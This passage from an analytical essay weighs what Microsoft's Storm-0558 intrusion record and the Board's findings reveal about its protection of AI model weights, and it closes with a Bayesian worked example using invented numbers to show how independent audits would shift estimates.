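Storm-0558 attacked from outside, and Microsoft's own investigation found no sign of a malicious employee, so the intrusion is weak evidence of how Microsoft would deal with a dishonest researcher. It is better evidence of how Microsoft deals with stolen accounts, because the group spent months on its network in 2021 posing as an engineer.

Missing logs would matter just as much for weights, because an investigator who suspected a researcher of copying a model would need the kind of records that Microsoft lacked for the stolen key. The Board's advice on logging did not mention AI models, but a company that followed it for its keys would have most of the tools and habits it needed to log access to weights.

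Slow detection would matter more for model weights than for email. Storm-0558 had access for at least a month before anyone noticed, but stopping it then still protected every email it had not yet read. A thief with a fast connection could copy all of MAI-Base-2 in under an hour, so an alert the next morning might help Microsoft find the culprit but would come too late to prevent the theft.

Microsoft's late correction of its public explanation is the failing that applies most easily to model weights, because it didn't depend on email technology. Managers and lawyers decided what to tell customers and when, and they would face the same decision after a theft of weights. The Board also found that Microsoft put off contacting CISA, and was reluctant to share data with it, until the company was more certain of the cause. Some caution is reasonable, since Microsoft's early advice led British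 investigators to examine the wrong devices. But after a theft of weights, governments might want an immediate warning, even an uncertain one, so they could prepare for misuse of the model.

Other failings are less relevant to model weights. Microsoft's failure to replace old keys is some evidence of poor routine maintenance, but it has no exact counterpart for weights, because a company cannot protect a model by replacing its weights every month, as it can with a key. The missing check on tokens would endanger weights only if the service that stored them had the same flaw.

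We can learn almost nothing from the 2023 intrusion about private use of a model by people who have permission to use it. Forged tokens looked wrong to anyone who examined them closely. A senior researcher's questions to an unreleased model would look like ordinary work unless someone read and understood them. Microsoft's use of digital escorts is more relevant, because the company relied for years on supervisors who often could not judge the work they oversaw.

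Microsoft's staff sometimes leak confidential information. In October 2026 Suleyman told a staff meeting that the company had privately compared MAI-Base-2 with OpenAI's models. Business Insider soon obtained the remark, and it appeared the next morning in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Leaks from staff meetings are common at large companies, and repeating a remark takes far less effort and nerve than copying terabytes of weights, so this leak is at most weak evidence about the people who can access the weights.

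### How well past conduct predicts present controls

No published study appears to measure how well a company's past security failures predict the quality of its controls over model weights. Researchers would need to inspect those controls at many AI developers and compare the results with each developer's history. Few outsiders have had the access to inspect them at even one. How much the Board's verdict should count is therefore a matter of judgement.

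*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to audit AI developers, treats governance and safety culture as slower to change than software and settings. It recommends that auditors examine culture in depth from time to time and monitor software and settings continuously. If that is right about the pace of change, the Board's finding about culture should still be some evidence about Microsoft's culture more than two and a half years later, while a finding about one server's settings could be out of date within days. But culture can change, and the Board's report came out before Microsoft expanded the initiative or tied executives' pay to security.

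Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company as a whole, including its information security and its internal use of models. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part of a system and draws conclusions about all of it. An auditor who inspected only Microsoft's training cluster could make this mistake by overlooking the company accounts that give access to it. Critics make the same mistake if they treat a security failure in an email service as proof that the weights are unsafe.

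### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can show how much the answer depends on these judgements. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that Microsoft's controls over its weights work as stated. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing that evidence if the controls work divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't. A ratio below 1 counts against Microsoft. Multiplying the starting odds by each ratio gives the final odds, and odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o* / (1 + *o*).

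The framework's statement gets a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, because companies with weak controls can publish reassuring statements too. If 90% of companies with working controls would publish one, and 75% of other companies would, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. The Board's finding gets 0.5, meaning it is half as likely at a company whose controls over weights work as at one whose controls don't. The initiative gets 1.5 because it involves real engineering, but no more than that because Microsoft reports the results itself.

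| Evidence | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability that the controls work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 1.00 | 50% |
| The framework's statement | 1.2 | 1.20 | 55% |
| The Board's finding | 0.5 | 0.60 | 38% |
| The initiative | 1.5 | 0.90 | 47% |

The outsider ends up close to the starting point, at about 47%. Someone who accepts most of the objections to carrying the record over might weaken the Board's ratio to 0.8, which would make the final odds 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.44, or about 59%. The two disagree sharply about whether an email intrusion is relevant to weights, but their estimates differ by only 12 percentage points, and neither would have much reason to feel confident.

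The multiplication is valid only if, once we know whether the controls work, learning about one piece of evidence would not change how likely the others are. This is doubtful here. Microsoft expanded the initiative after the Board's criticism, and the Board already knew about the initiative when it reached its verdict. Microsoft also wrote both the framework and the progress reports, so a habit of describing itself favourably would affect both.

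This can change the result considerably. If Microsoft would have announced a large security programme after such a damaging report whether or not it could protect its weights, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, and the estimate stays at 38%. The initiative's detailed results could still justify a higher ratio, but only for what they add beyond the fact that Microsoft responded.

A good audit would shift these estimates much more. Suppose independent auditors inspected the controls over weights and would pass 90% of companies whose controls worked, but only 9% of companies whose controls didn't. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and raise the first outsider's estimate from 47% to 90%. It would raise the more sympathetic person's estimate from 59% to about 94%, so most of their disagreement would disappear. A failed audit would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.11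 and cut the first outsider's estimate to 9%.

An audit justifies a ratio like that only if the auditors can find out things the company hasn't chosen to show them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with auditors depending more on information from the company at the lower levels. They describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, they recommend level 2, which gives auditors more access to private information. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the authors think neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet.

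If auditors mainly reviewed documents that Microsoft had selected, a pass might justify a ratio of 2, which would raise the first estimate only to about 64%. Even a thorough audit could go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, which might happen if Microsoft moved its weights to a new cluster or gave another company a copy.
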